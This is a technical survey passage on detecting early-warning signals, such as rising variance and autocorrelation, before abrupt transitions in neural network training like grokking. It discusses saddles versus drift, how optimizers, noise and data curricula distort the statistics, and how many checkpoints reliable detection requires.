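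This model easily meets the slow-driver requirement. A displacement off the plane decays at a rate of about 3, so it relaxes in about a third of a time unit, while the drift along the plane takes about 1,000 time units. The ratio is around 3,000, far above the minimum of ten. But the decay rate is the same everywhere on the plane, so the drift has no bifurcation to reach, and checking only the separation of time scales would not reveal this.

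Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a general version for gradient descent in continuous time, with the equation

w′ = −∇F(w) − λw,

where F is the training loss without weight decay. As λ becomes very small, the run separates into two phases. In the first, the weights behave as if there were no weight decay and settle on a connected set of solutions. In the second, which begins at a time of order 1/λ, they move along that set in whichever direction shrinks them fastest. The part of the weight decay that points off the set has little effect, because the loss pushes the weights straight back.

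This is a fast–slow system of the kind in Kuehn's equations. The distance from the set of solutions is the fast state, the position along the set is the slow control parameter, and λ plays the role of ε. Tipping theory would apply if the drift carried the network to a place where the set stops attracting it. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, since one of its conditions is that every nonzero curvature stays above some positive constant along the whole set. Boursier and colleagues therefore explain delayed improvement without a loss of stability. One of their examples is linear regression, where the curvature is the same everywhere.

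A bifurcation could still occur in networks that violate the condition. In another example, the model fills in the missing entries of a 20 × 20 table with only three underlying patterns. Training fits the known half of the entries by time 1. From about time 100, all but three of the patterns in the model's answer begin to fade, and by about time 10,000 the answer matches the full table. For problems of this type, the proof has to exclude certain degenerate points, and a drift towards simple solutions seems to lead to them. Boursier and colleagues leave open how to treat these points. Measuring the curvatures there would help anyone looking for a bifurcation in the drift.

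The account also has limits as an explanation of standard grokking. The theorem covers regression with weights that stay bounded, but most grokking experiments use classification with cross-entropy, where the loss reaches zero only as the weights grow without bound. In the clamping experiment, networks grokked even while the weight norm was constant, so movement between solutions may matter more than the fall in the norm.

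The usual statistics would be of little use for detecting a drift. Fluctuations off the set stay the same unless the curvature or the noise changes, and there may be no fluctuations along the set to measure. When a regression model fits every example exactly, the gradient of the training loss is zero for every minibatch, so minibatch sampling produces no noise.

### Other readings of the grokking plateau

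*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* describes the plateau differently, as a long period in which the weights stay confined to a low-dimensional subspace. Curvature builds up in the directions outside the subspace until the network leaves this "metastable regime" and generalises. A metastable state survives small disturbances but doesn't last forever. In networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97, a single direction accounted for 68–83% of the variation in the attention weights over the run. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points outside the subspace prevented grokking, and stronger suppression had more effect. Artificially raising the commutator defect, the paper's measure of curvature, had no effect.

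These results don't show that anything held the network in place, because a drift also produces a nearly straight path. In the model with three weights, the path along the plane is exactly straight, so one direction accounts for all the variation even though nothing confines the weights to it. The paper shows that the paths are more concentrated than a random walk, but the path of a steady drift would be too. The suppression experiment is more informative. It shows that the network needs to move outside the subspace to generalise, but not that it had to overcome a barrier first. To test for metastability, a researcher could push copies of the network out of the subspace during the plateau and see whether they return.

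A third interpretation is that grokking resembles the relaxation of a glass. Glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to settle into their most stable arrangement, after which they rearrange extremely slowly. In this analogy, memorising the training data corresponds to the rapid cooling, and the late generalisation to the slow rearrangement. The plateau would then be out of equilibrium throughout, so its fluctuations would not indicate how close it is to a threshold.

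In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this emphasis on slow glassy relaxation to an earlier paper and argue that a transition fits their own data better. They trained networks on addition modulo a prime, varying the prime and the fraction of the data used for training, with 50 seeds per setting. Their order parameter measures how strongly a network's internal activity concentrates in five directions. It rose as the training fraction passed roughly 40%, and the rise became sharper for larger primes. The largest differences between seeds also kept growing with the prime, whereas they would level off if the change were gradual.

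Bi and colleagues kept the training fraction constant within each run and averaged the order parameter over the last 40 measurements. The boundary they found therefore separates runs with different training fractions, and no run crosses it during training. This evidence doesn't address the question that matters for warning signals, because a sharp boundary in the training fraction is compatible with a saddle, a drift or a glassy relaxation during each run's plateau.

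### Slow learning and critical slowing down in the data

The term "critical slowing down" also appears in work on networks that learn slowly for another reason. *The critical slowing down in training diffusion models* (Del Bono, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) studies a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing random noise. The training data came from a mathematical model of a magnet. As the magnet approaches its critical point, distant parts become correlated and simulations take longer to become independent of their starting state. The network also trained more slowly on data from nearer the critical point.

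For data with little added noise, the network's error in learning a pattern of spatial frequency k decays exponentially, with a relaxation time of (k² + m²)/η steps, where η is the learning rate and m measures the magnet's distance from its critical point. Errors at small k decay fastest, and they limit the learning rate because a higher one would make them overshoot and diverge. Under that limit, errors in fine patterns, which have large k, decay slowly.

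For example, the formulas can be applied to a one-dimensional magnet of length 20, with points 0.5 apart, at the highest stable learning rate. The slowest pattern then has a relaxation time of 57 steps if m = 0.5 and 200 steps at the critical point, where m = 0. Doubling the length raises the relaxation time at the critical point to 800 steps.

The critical point here is a property of the magnet. The value of m is fixed before training starts, and each pattern's relaxation time stays the same throughout training. The network isn't approaching a threshold, and runs on data closer to the critical point would show longer relaxation times without a jump in any of them. Del Bono and colleagues also report that with a second linear layer, training time grows with the logarithm of the magnet's length instead of its square, so the slowness depends on the architecture as well as the data.

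A loss curve can seem to show slowing down even when the underlying decay rates are fixed. Suppose the loss is the sum of two parts that start equal and decay exponentially, with relaxation times of 1 and 100. The decay time of the total, estimated from its slope, starts at about 2 and rises toward 100 as the fast part disappears.

### Tests for a real equilibrium

Three measurements help to distinguish these cases. The first column of results below refers to the direction in which the network eventually leaves the plateau, or to the slowest direction if it never leaves.

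| Case | Curvature | A copy pushed slightly in that direction | Effect of smaller starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium weakening towards a fold | Positive, falling to zero | Returns, more slowly at later checkpoints | Little, if the run has settled |
| Saddle | Negative | Moves away exponentially | Longer plateau |
| Drift along solutions | Close to zero | Stays displaced or returns very slowly | Usually a shorter plateau |
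| Slow learning | Positive and steady | Returns slowly, at a steady rate | Usually little |

The quickest way to test whether a plateau is a saddle is to check the sign of the Hessian's lowest eigenvalue, because a researcher can compute it at a single checkpoint without storing the whole matrix. The calculation should use the full training data and include weight decay. The researcher should also check that the gradient is close to zero, since negative curvature on an ordinary slope doesn't indicate a saddle. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a positive number, so it changes how fast the network moves in each direction but not whether a stationary point is a saddle.

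A slightly negative eigenvalue may not matter. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a displacement along a direction of curvature −0.001 takes a million steps to grow by a factor of e, which is too slow to explain the end of a plateau that lasts 10,000 steps. For the instability to explain it, the growth time should be several times shorter than the plateau.

Pushing a copy of the network tests stability more directly, but a push in a random direction can mislead. In a network with a million weights, only about a thousandth of a random push points in any given direction. If that direction is unstable and the others are stable, the copy first moves back towards the original run. In the linear network, the unstable part needs 6.9τ to grow a thousandfold, twice as long as the plateau from u = 0.001. A researcher who stopped watching before then would conclude that the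 network was at a stable equilibrium. It is better to push along the direction of lowest curvature, or along the difference between the weights before and after the jump in an earlier pass over the same stretch of training.

The last test is to repeat the run with all starting weights scaled up or down. Near the saddle of the linear network, dividing the starting weights by ten divides u by 100 and lengthens the plateau by 2.3τ. When the plateau is due to drift, larger starting weights usually lengthen it, because they tend to leave the network further from the smallest solution. In the model with three weights, doubling the distance along the plane adds 0.69/λ to the time before the answer becomes correct.

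Noise can hide the effect of the starting weights near a saddle. With σ = 0.01 in the units used above, noise soon typically contributes five times as much to the displacement as a start at u = 0.000001 does, so a smaller start would hardly lengthen the plateau. Runs on the full training data avoid this problem, provided they still show the jump. This test is weaker than the other two because the scale of the starting weights can also change how the network learns, or change a driver that depends on the weights.

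Positive curvature at one checkpoint and a copy that returns after being perturbed are enough to show a local equilibrium in the tested direction. Showing that the equilibrium is weakening would require slower recovery at later checkpoints with the same learning rate.

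## How the optimizer alters variance and autocorrelation

Even near a stable equilibrium, a run's variance and autocorrelation depend on the optimizer as well as the equilibrium. A learning-rate schedule, momentum or Adam can change these statistics while the loss landscape stays the same. The fold formulas also assume that noise is small, independent from one moment to the next and constant in strength, and minibatch noise can violate all three assumptions.

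### The noisy update

Take a single direction of curvature h, and let x be the displacement from the minimum. The full gradient is hx, and a minibatch adds a sampling error ξ with mean zero and variance σ². One step of plain gradient descent then gives

x′ = (1 − ηh)x + ηξ,

where the sign of ξ doesn't matter. If each error is independent of x and of earlier errors, the lag-1 autocorrelation is the factor in front of x. The variance V must reproduce itself from one step to the next, so V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ². Solving for V gives

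lag-1 autocorrelation = 1 − ηh

variance = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)).

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the same variance for a whole weight vector and show that the noise must have finite variance but need not be Gaussian. An equilibrium exists only when ηh is below 2. For small ηh, the variance is close to ησ²/(2h), which *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) identifies as the continuous-time limit of the exact result. The example values below use h = σ = 1.

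| Learning rate η | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 19 |

Cutting the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.99, just as a tenfold fall in curvature would. This rise is a false alarm because the landscape hasn't changed, and any run whose learning rate decays towards zero will produce it. The variance falls at the same time, but that doesn't reliably identify a false alarm, because a real loss of stability can also raise the autocorrelation and lower the variance if the noise depends on the curvature.

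At η = 1.9 the run is close to the overshooting instability. The variance is large, but the autocorrelation is −0.9 because the displacement changes sign at almost every step. Someone who looks only for rising autocorrelation will miss the approaching instability. Saving only every second step would also hide the overshooting, since the correlation over two steps is +0.81, which looks like slow recovery.

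Falling variance and autocorrelation aren't evidence of safety either. When the learning rate η is fixed and the curvature h rises, autocorrelation falls until the stability limit, while variance falls until ηh reaches 1 and then rises. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes a different case, in which a valley gets narrower without getting shallower. The state returns to the bottom faster, but the edge is also closer. Narrowing the valley by a factor k makes escapes happen k² times sooner. In the paper's simulations of a population losing its territory, both variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half before collapse. None of the 5,000 simulated populations survived beyond 871 time units.

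### Measuring time in accumulated learning rate

A simple way to fix the learning-rate false alarm is to measure time by the sum of the learning rates used so far instead of by steps. In these units, the relaxation time is about 1/h at any small learning rate. In the example above, one unit is 10 steps at η = 0.1 and 100 steps at η = 0.01, and the autocorrelation over one unit is 0.35 and 0.37, respectively. The variance must also be divided by η, which gives 0.53 and 0.50.

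In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, runs on the SCAN task took about 1,700 steps to grok at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 115,000 at 0.00001. The step counts differ 68-fold, but the accumulated learning rates (steps multiplied by learning rate) are 1.7 and 1.15, which differ by a factor of only 1.5. This rough check compares only the highest and lowest of the five learning rates in the experiment.

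Rescaling time can't bring the run to equilibrium. After the learning rate is cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the variance takes about 230 steps to come within 10% of its new level when h = 1, and about a hundred times longer when h = 0.01. The cut can also change h, because it raises the stability limit, and the sharpness of a run that was at the old limit may start to rise again. The corrections also fail near the overshooting instability, where ηh isn't small.

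### How noise depends on the weights

The learning rate schedule also affects whether the noise is small enough. When time is measured as accumulated learning rate, the noise strength is √η·σ, so the exponent in the earlier escape formula becomes 2H/(ησ²), where H is the barrier height. If the exponent is 5 at the peak learning rate, it is 50 after a tenfold cut. Noise that can easily push the state over a barrier early in the schedule may therefore be unable to do so later.

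The noise also differs between directions. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) lists three common assumptions about it: that it is equally strong in all directions, that its variance in each direction is proportional to the curvature, and, for squared loss close to a perfect fit, that its variance is proportional to the curvature times the current loss. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that the variance is proportional to the curvature, up to constant factors, in the model it analyses.

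Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, argue that noise covariance is proportional to curvature only in a special case. In their theory, the noise depends on the average of the squared curvatures of individual examples, while the Hessian is the average of the curvatures themselves. Within single fully connected layers, they found that noise variance grew as a power of curvature, with an exponent between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy.

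The exponent strongly affects early warning. If h falls from 1 to 0.1 at a constant learning rate of 0.1, the equilibrium really weakens, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.90 to 0.99 in every row of this table.

| Noise variance σ² | Variance at h = 1 | Variance at h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.053 | 0.503 |
| Proportional to h | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Proportional to h^1.5 | 0.053 | 0.016 |
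| Proportional to h² | 0.053 | 0.005 |

When the noise is proportional to curvature, the variance gives no warning. In the last row, both statistics have the same values as after the tenfold cut in the learning rate. No one can distinguish a real loss of stability from a learning-rate schedule using these two statistics alone, so the record has to include the schedule.

The lower rows may be unreliable near a fold because the power laws compare many directions at one moment, and a single direction that weakens over time needn't follow them. The average curvature can also approach zero because positive and negative curvatures from different examples cancel. If half the examples have curvature 1 and the other half −0.8, the average is 0.1 but the average square is still 0.82. Under Zhang and colleagues' theory, the noise would then stay strong and the variance would rise after all. The noise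 along the critical direction therefore needs to be measured.

Noise strength also changes during training. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that total noise and total curvature both decreased as a diffusion model trained. If the noise variance is proportional to curvature times loss, a tenfold fall in the loss lowers the variance of the weights tenfold, even if the curvature and recovery rate stay the same.

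Curvature that differs between minibatches causes a further problem, because the noise then grows with the displacement. If minibatch curvatures have mean h and variance s², the variance of x becomes

η²σ²/(1 − (1 − ηh)² − η²s²).

With h = 1 and s = 0.5, the variance grows without bound at η = 1.6 instead of 2. The autocorrelation is only −0.6 at that point, so an analyst who waited for it to approach −1 would detect the instability too late.

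Minibatch noise can also stabilize a state that would be unstable without it. Two hidden units with identical weights receive identical gradients from every example, so the noise can't separate them. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) studies how training gets trapped near such symmetric arrangements. Suppose the distance between the units would grow at rate μ without noise, and the noise is ζ times the distance. The logarithm of the distance then drifts at μ − ζ²/2, so the noise keeps the units together if ζ² > 2μ. When time is measured in accumulated learning rate, ζ² is proportional to the learning rate η. If μ = 0.1 and ζ² = 0.4, the units stay together, but a tenfold cut in η reduces ζ² to 0.04 and causes a real transition in which they separate.

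Ramachandran and Sra also predict a spike in the relative variance across runs when groups of units merge. If a merger doubles the measured quantity, the relative variance peaks at 1/8, when the merger has happened in a third of the runs. The spike occurs because the merger has happened in some runs and not others, so it would appear even without any slowing down.

### Heavy tails

Extreme minibatch errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy tails in a small language model at the start of training and at step 4,000. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) trained a 70-million-parameter language model and estimated a tail index of about 1.5. An index below 2 means the idealised noise has infinite variance. To allow for this, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed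 Noise*, assume only that some moment of the noise between the first and the second is finite, and let the noise grow with the gradient.

With an index of 1.5, the variance estimated from n independent samples grows roughly as the cube root of n, so a thousand times as many samples give an estimate about ten times as large. The true variance at fixed weights is finite because a finite training set has a limited number of possible minibatches, but estimates from a window of ordinary length may still behave as if it were infinite. A single extreme minibatch can then raise the estimated variance enough to look like a warning. Autocorrelation is less sensitive because a large shock affects both the covariance and the variance used to compute it.

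A researcher can measure gradient noise directly. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) holds a checkpoint fixed, computes the gradient on the full training set, and records how far each minibatch gradient is from it, before the optimizer changes either gradient. Repeating this at several checkpoints shows whether the strength or tails of the noise change. The experiment records the overall size of the noise, but correcting an early-warning statistic would also require its component along the monitored direction.

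### Noise that is correlated in time

Most training programs shuffle the data and go through all of it before repeating any example. At fixed weights, the errors in the minibatch gradients therefore sum to zero over one epoch, so an error in one direction makes later errors in the opposite direction slightly more likely. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate that with M minibatches per epoch, the correlation between errors k steps apart is exactly −(M − k)/(M(M − 1)) for k from 1 to M.

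With M = 1,000 batches per epoch, the correlation between the gradient errors of neighbouring batches is only −0.001, but over all lags the correlations add up to −1 and cancel the noise in the long run. They have little effect on directions in which the weights recover well within an epoch. In flatter directions, the weights fluctuate less than they would under independent noise. Kühn and Rosenow assume noise proportional to curvature, and find that below a certain curvature the weight variance falls in proportion to the curvature. In a small image classifier, accounting for the correlations reduced the predicted fluctuations in the loss by 62%.

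This limits how far the warning signals can rise before a fold. Even if the noise strength stays constant as h falls to zero, the variance levels off at about η²σ²M/6, the value that independent noise would give at a relaxation time of a third of an epoch. The lag-1 autocorrelation levels off at 1 − 3/M, which is 0.997 for M = 1,000. Small data sets are the most affected. The limit doesn't apply to a language model trained on each document once, because its epoch is the whole run.

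Errors can also be positively correlated, for instance when the program reads documents grouped by source. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen model such correlation as red noise, whose fluctuations decay at a rate β while the state recovers at a rate α. They find that variance still diverges and autocorrelation still approaches 1 before a fold. Variance rises faster than with independent noise, but a reliable estimate needs a longer window when correlations are stronger.

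Their formulas also show that false alarms are possible. If α stays at 1 and the noise keeps the same variance but becomes slower, with β falling from 10 to 0.5, the system's variance rises sevenfold. The autocorrelation between measurements one time unit apart rises from 0.41 to 0.85. A change in the order of the data could therefore raise both statistics with no loss of stability.

### Momentum separates recovery from autocorrelation

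Momentum gives the optimizer a memory measured in steps, and measuring time by accumulated learning rate can't remove it. In Itin's optimizer with momentum 0.9, a displacement shrinks at a constant log rate of −0.0527 per step until the sharpness is 0.07% below the stability limit. Repeatedly displacing a copy of the network and timing its return would therefore give almost no warning of this instability.

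Variance and autocorrelation do change. Let R be the sharpness divided by the stability limit, as before, and b the momentum coefficient. Eliminating the momentum from Itin's two equations leaves

next x = (1 + b)(1 − 2R) × present x − b × previous x + noise.

Multiplying by the current x and averaging gives a lag-1 autocorrelation of 1 − 2R. According to Itin, the variance is ησ²/(2h(1 − R)). The last column below assumes that the sharpness changes while η and σ stay constant.

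| R | Change in log displacement per step | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance relative to R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0527 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.0527 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.0527 | −0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | −0.0527 | −0.98 | 25 |

The displacement swings back and forth, and the swings shrink at a steady rate. The recovery rate describes this shrinking, while the lag-1 autocorrelation depends mostly on how far the swing goes in one step. Without momentum, both statistics are the same functions of R, so the same curves apply to either optimizer once R is known.

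Momentum is less of an obstacle before a fold, where R falls towards zero. With a coefficient of 0.9, the recovery rate stays flat only in directions that would recover in fewer than about 38 steps without momentum. In slower directions, it falls with the curvature as usual.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen similarly find that variance can grow while the recovery rate stays constant in a continuous model of a particle with inertia and friction. If c is the friction and α the curvature, the recovery rate is c/2 as long as α exceeds c²/4, and falls only when α drops below that value. The variance is proportional to 1/α throughout. With c = 1 and measurements one time unit apart, lowering α from 4 to 0.25 leaves the recovery rate at 0.5, while the variance grows 16-fold and the autocorrelation rises from −0.07 to 0.91. The continuous model cannot become unstable by overshooting, so it is a guide to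 the effects of momentum near a fold but not near the stability limit.

The particle's velocity has constant variance, and its autocorrelation doesn't approach 1 before the fold. In training, the velocity corresponds to the optimizer's update, so a record of update sizes is unlikely to show signs of an approaching fold, even when a record of the weights would.

### Adam's changing scale

Adam divides each weight's gradient by r, the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The effective learning rate, η/r, therefore changes with the gradients. Near a minimum, noise usually makes up most of the gradient, so r is close to σ. If we ignore Adam's momentum, the autocorrelation becomes 1 − ηh/σ and the variance becomes about ησ/(2h).

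Stronger gradient noise raises the variance under both plain gradient descent and Adam, but it raises the autocorrelation only under Adam. With learning rate η = 0.01 and curvature h = 1, increasing the noise level σ from 0.1 to 1 under Adam raises the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.99 and the variance almost tenfold, even though the loss landscape is unchanged. Under plain gradient descent with constant noise, a tenfold fall in curvature has the same effect. Cutting the minibatch to a hundredth of its size would increase σ by this much, and so would moving to much noisier data.

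Adam can also hide a real change. If the critical direction coincides with a single weight and the noise variance is proportional to h², then r falls in proportion to h. The effective learning rate rises to compensate, so variance and autocorrelation stay the same. Adam scales the learning rate separately for each weight, so this compensation would be weaker for a direction spread over many weights.

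Adam's running average of squared gradients takes about 1,000 steps to adjust with a typical averaging coefficient of 0.999, so a sudden change in the noise can appear as a gradual trend in the autocorrelation. Itin also points out that if a gradient alternates in sign for longer than this, the size of Adam's steps barely depends on the size of the gradient.

A researcher can correct for Adam by accumulating η/r instead of η, but this is reliable only if the monitored direction lies mostly in weights with similar values of r. Logging r at every checkpoint at least shows whether a rise in autocorrelation coincided with a change in r.

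### Changing data and data the model generates

A curriculum, which deliberately changes the mixture of training data, can alter the noise without weakening any equilibrium. Suppose a run moves gradually from one data source to another, and each source has a curvature of 1 and a gradient variance of 1, but their minima are four units apart. When the new source makes up a share p of the data, the difference between the sources adds 16p(1 − p) to the noise variance, which therefore climbs from 1 to 5 at the halfway point and then falls back. Under plain gradient descent, the variance of the weights rises and falls with the noise while the autocorrelation stays constant. Under Adam, both rise and then fall. Computing gradients separately for each source would show that the change in noise comes from the mixture.

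When a model trains on its own output, as in the self-training that Farid describes, the data depend on the weights. As a simple illustration, let a model with one weight x fit the average m of its data, and let a share q of the data come from the model itself, with average x. The gradient is then

h(x − (1 − q)m − qx) = h(1 − q)(x − m).

The recovery rate is ηh(1 − q) per step. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, raising q from 0 to 0.9 raises the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.99 and, with constant noise, the variance almost tenfold. This slowing down is real, because at q = 1 nothing pulls the model back towards m. The model then starts to wander at random rather than jump, as in Pan's account of catastrophic overfitting.

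The Hessian doesn't show the change, because the curvature computed on a fixed batch is still h. This calculation leaves out how the data depend on the weights. Continuing a run and its displaced copy on identical minibatches also leaves out this dependence.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This can cause an abrupt improvement with rising noise, even when there is no equilibrium. For example, a model might solve a task with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and receive a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the simplest version of the method, the average update to x is proportional to p(1 − p) and its noise variance is p(1 − p)³. Of the time the model takes to go from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, it spends 88% below p = 0.1. During that plateau, the noise variance grows more than sevenfold because successes become less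 rare. A variance alarm would therefore precede the abrupt improvement, even though the model had been improving slowly from the start.

To measure recovery in such a run, the original and the displaced copy must each generate their own data, with the same prompts and random numbers where possible, so that the difference between them includes the feedback through the data. If the difference shrinks, the model has an equilibrium under its real training conditions, and comparing how fast the difference shrinks at successive checkpoints can show whether that equilibrium is weakening.

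## How many checkpoints the statistics need

Even a run that meets the assumptions about equilibrium, driver and noise can fail to show a warning signal, because researchers must estimate variance and autocorrelation from a limited number of measurements. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how long the run lasts relative to its relaxation time and how often researchers recorded its state.

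### From a record to a warning

In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) set out the usual procedure and tried it on a simulated plant population. Grazing increased slowly until the population collapsed at about time step 970. They kept the data from before the collapse, subtracted a smoothed version of the curve, and slid a 485-point window along what remained, calculating the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation at each position.

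They measured how steadily each statistic rose with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and near 0 if there is no trend. For autocorrelation it was 0.94. They then fitted a stationary random process to the detrended data, generated 1,000 artificial records from it, and counted how many had a trend at least as strong. At most one record did for autocorrelation, compared with about 7% for the standard deviation. The rise in standard deviation was therefore not significant at the usual 5% level, even with almost a thousand evenly spaced points and a fold that was certain to be there.

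The record has to end before the jump, and someone watching a live run doesn't know when the jump will come. Detrending can remove too much or too little. Dakos and colleagues found that a very narrow smoother followed the fluctuations so closely that it removed them, and the standard deviation sometimes seemed to fall. A smoother that is too broad leaves some of the trend in the data. A straight-line change of size L across a window adds L²/12 to the variance, so if a loss falls by 0.1 while fluctuating with a standard deviation of 0.01, the leftover trend contributes about eight times as much variance as the fluctuations. Filling gaps by interpolation raises the autocorrelation, because each interpolated point lies between its neighbours.

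A longer window reduces sampling error but mixes data from different values of the control parameter. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) advises keeping each window approximately stationary and checking that variance and autocorrelation both rise, since a one-off shock mostly affects variance. In a window of 100 points, a single reading ten standard deviations from the mean doubles the variance until the window moves past that reading.

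Neighbouring windows in the trend test share all but one of their points, so their statistics drift together even when the system isn't changing. A record of 970 points contains only two windows of 485 that share no data. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, point out that the standard significance test for Kendall's correlation assumes independent values, and that with enough data the test will report a trend whether or not there is a signal. In one of their simulations of a stable system, the correlation reached 0.7 by chance.

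Artificial records avoid this problem if they resemble a run without a transition. A stationary process, for example, has no learning-rate schedule, so it can't show which trends the schedule produces. Real runs that used the same schedule and never jumped are a better comparison.

### Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart

The autocorrelation between two checkpoints is exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the number of steps between them and τ is the relaxation time. The table shows what can be measured from 100 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. The values are illustrative and are calculated for a state variable that fluctuates around a fixed equilibrium.

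| Relaxation time in steps | Autocorrelation between checkpoints | Error on the autocorrelation | Error on the variance | Equivalent number of independent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.10 | 14% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 16% | 76 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 45% | 10 |

If the relaxation time is 100 steps, each fluctuation has decayed long before the next checkpoint. Doubling the relaxation time to 200 steps raises the autocorrelation to only 0.007, far less than its error of 0.10. The autocorrelation doesn't reach twice its error until the relaxation time is about 620 steps. By then, a system approaching a fold has covered 97% of the distance to the threshold.

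Sparse sampling affects variance less than autocorrelation because variance measures how widely the state is spread at any one time. Its true value doesn't depend on the spacing between checkpoints, so wide spacing only reduces the number of points available to estimate it. With constant noise, variance doubles when the relaxation time doubles, which happens 75% of the way to a fold. But variance also responds to changes in the noise, and sparse checkpoints don't provide a usable autocorrelation to compare it with.

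Checkpoints can also be too close together. When the relaxation time is 10,000 steps, neighbouring checkpoints are strongly correlated, and 100 of them give no better an estimate of the variance than ten independent points would. For autocorrelation, a lag of about one relaxation time works best, because the autocorrelation is then most sensitive to small changes in the relaxation time. Someone who records every step can choose that lag afterwards.

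### How many points are enough

The relative error of a variance estimated from n independent points is √(2/n), or 32% for 20 points and 14% for 100. The error of an estimated autocorrelation ρ is about √((1 − ρ²)/n). If the true autocorrelation is 0.37, the error is 0.09 with 100 checkpoints and 0.21 with 20, so an estimate from 20 checkpoints could easily be anywhere between 0 and 0.8.

When measurements are close together, the error of a variance estimate depends more on the number of relaxation times in the window than on the number of measurements. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the relative error in this case as √(2/(αT)), where α is the recovery rate and T is the length of the window. The error for a window of 20 relaxation times is therefore 32%, whether the window contains 200 measurements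 or 20,000.

Detecting a change takes more data than measuring a single value. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen require the difference from the initial value to exceed the combined error margins of both estimates. At a 95% margin (1.96 standard errors), their formulas imply that detecting a doubled relaxation time in closely spaced data takes a window of about 113 initial relaxation times using variance, or 90 using autocorrelation. If checkpoints are far enough apart to be independent, detecting a doubled variance by the same criterion takes about 70 checkpoints per window. Wider spacing lengthens the window required for autocorrelation. In their monthly ocean record, detection at one point took about 75 years of data using autocorrelation, compared with 50 using variance.

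The estimates also get worse as the threshold approaches and the relaxation time grows. In a window of 20,000 steps, the error on the variance is 22% when the relaxation time is 500 steps and 45% when it is 2,000. In the simulations in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* (Brock and Carpenter, 2012), the indicators usually rose before a transition but became very uncertain close to it.

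### Public checkpoints and the width of a transition

Pythia, the family of open language models whose early checkpoints Nakaishi and colleagues analysed, has 154 public checkpoints per model. They cover the starting weights, each doubling from step 1 to step 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in 2025, has one checkpoint every 40,000 steps for the main part of its training.

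These schedules are coarse compared with a well-known transition, the formation of induction heads. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed it earlier in the text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads form abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so if the same range applies, the transition lasts from about step 1,200 to step 2,400. Only the checkpoint at step 2,000 falls within it. SmolLM3's first checkpoint after the start comes at about 94 billion tokens, long after the transition should be over.

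Pythia has 12 unevenly spaced checkpoints before step 1,200. If the relaxation time stayed at 100 steps, the autocorrelation would be 0.99 between steps 1 and 2 but only 0.08 between steps 256 and 512, a drop caused entirely by the spacing. Even a record of every step would be too short unless the relaxation time were about 10 steps or less, because 113 relaxation times would have to fit into 1,200 steps. The evenly spaced part of the Pythia record could provide at most two separate windows of 70 checkpoints, and only for a transition at the very end of training.

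### Short records in ecology and medicine

Boettiger and Hastings measured how often the usual procedure fails on records of realistic length, using a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, then simulated 500 new records from each model. For each simulated record, they calculated the variance in a sliding window half the record's length and used Kendall's correlation to decide whether the variance was rising.

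| Record | Number of points | Transitions detected at a 5% false-alarm rate | False alarms when detecting 90% of transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

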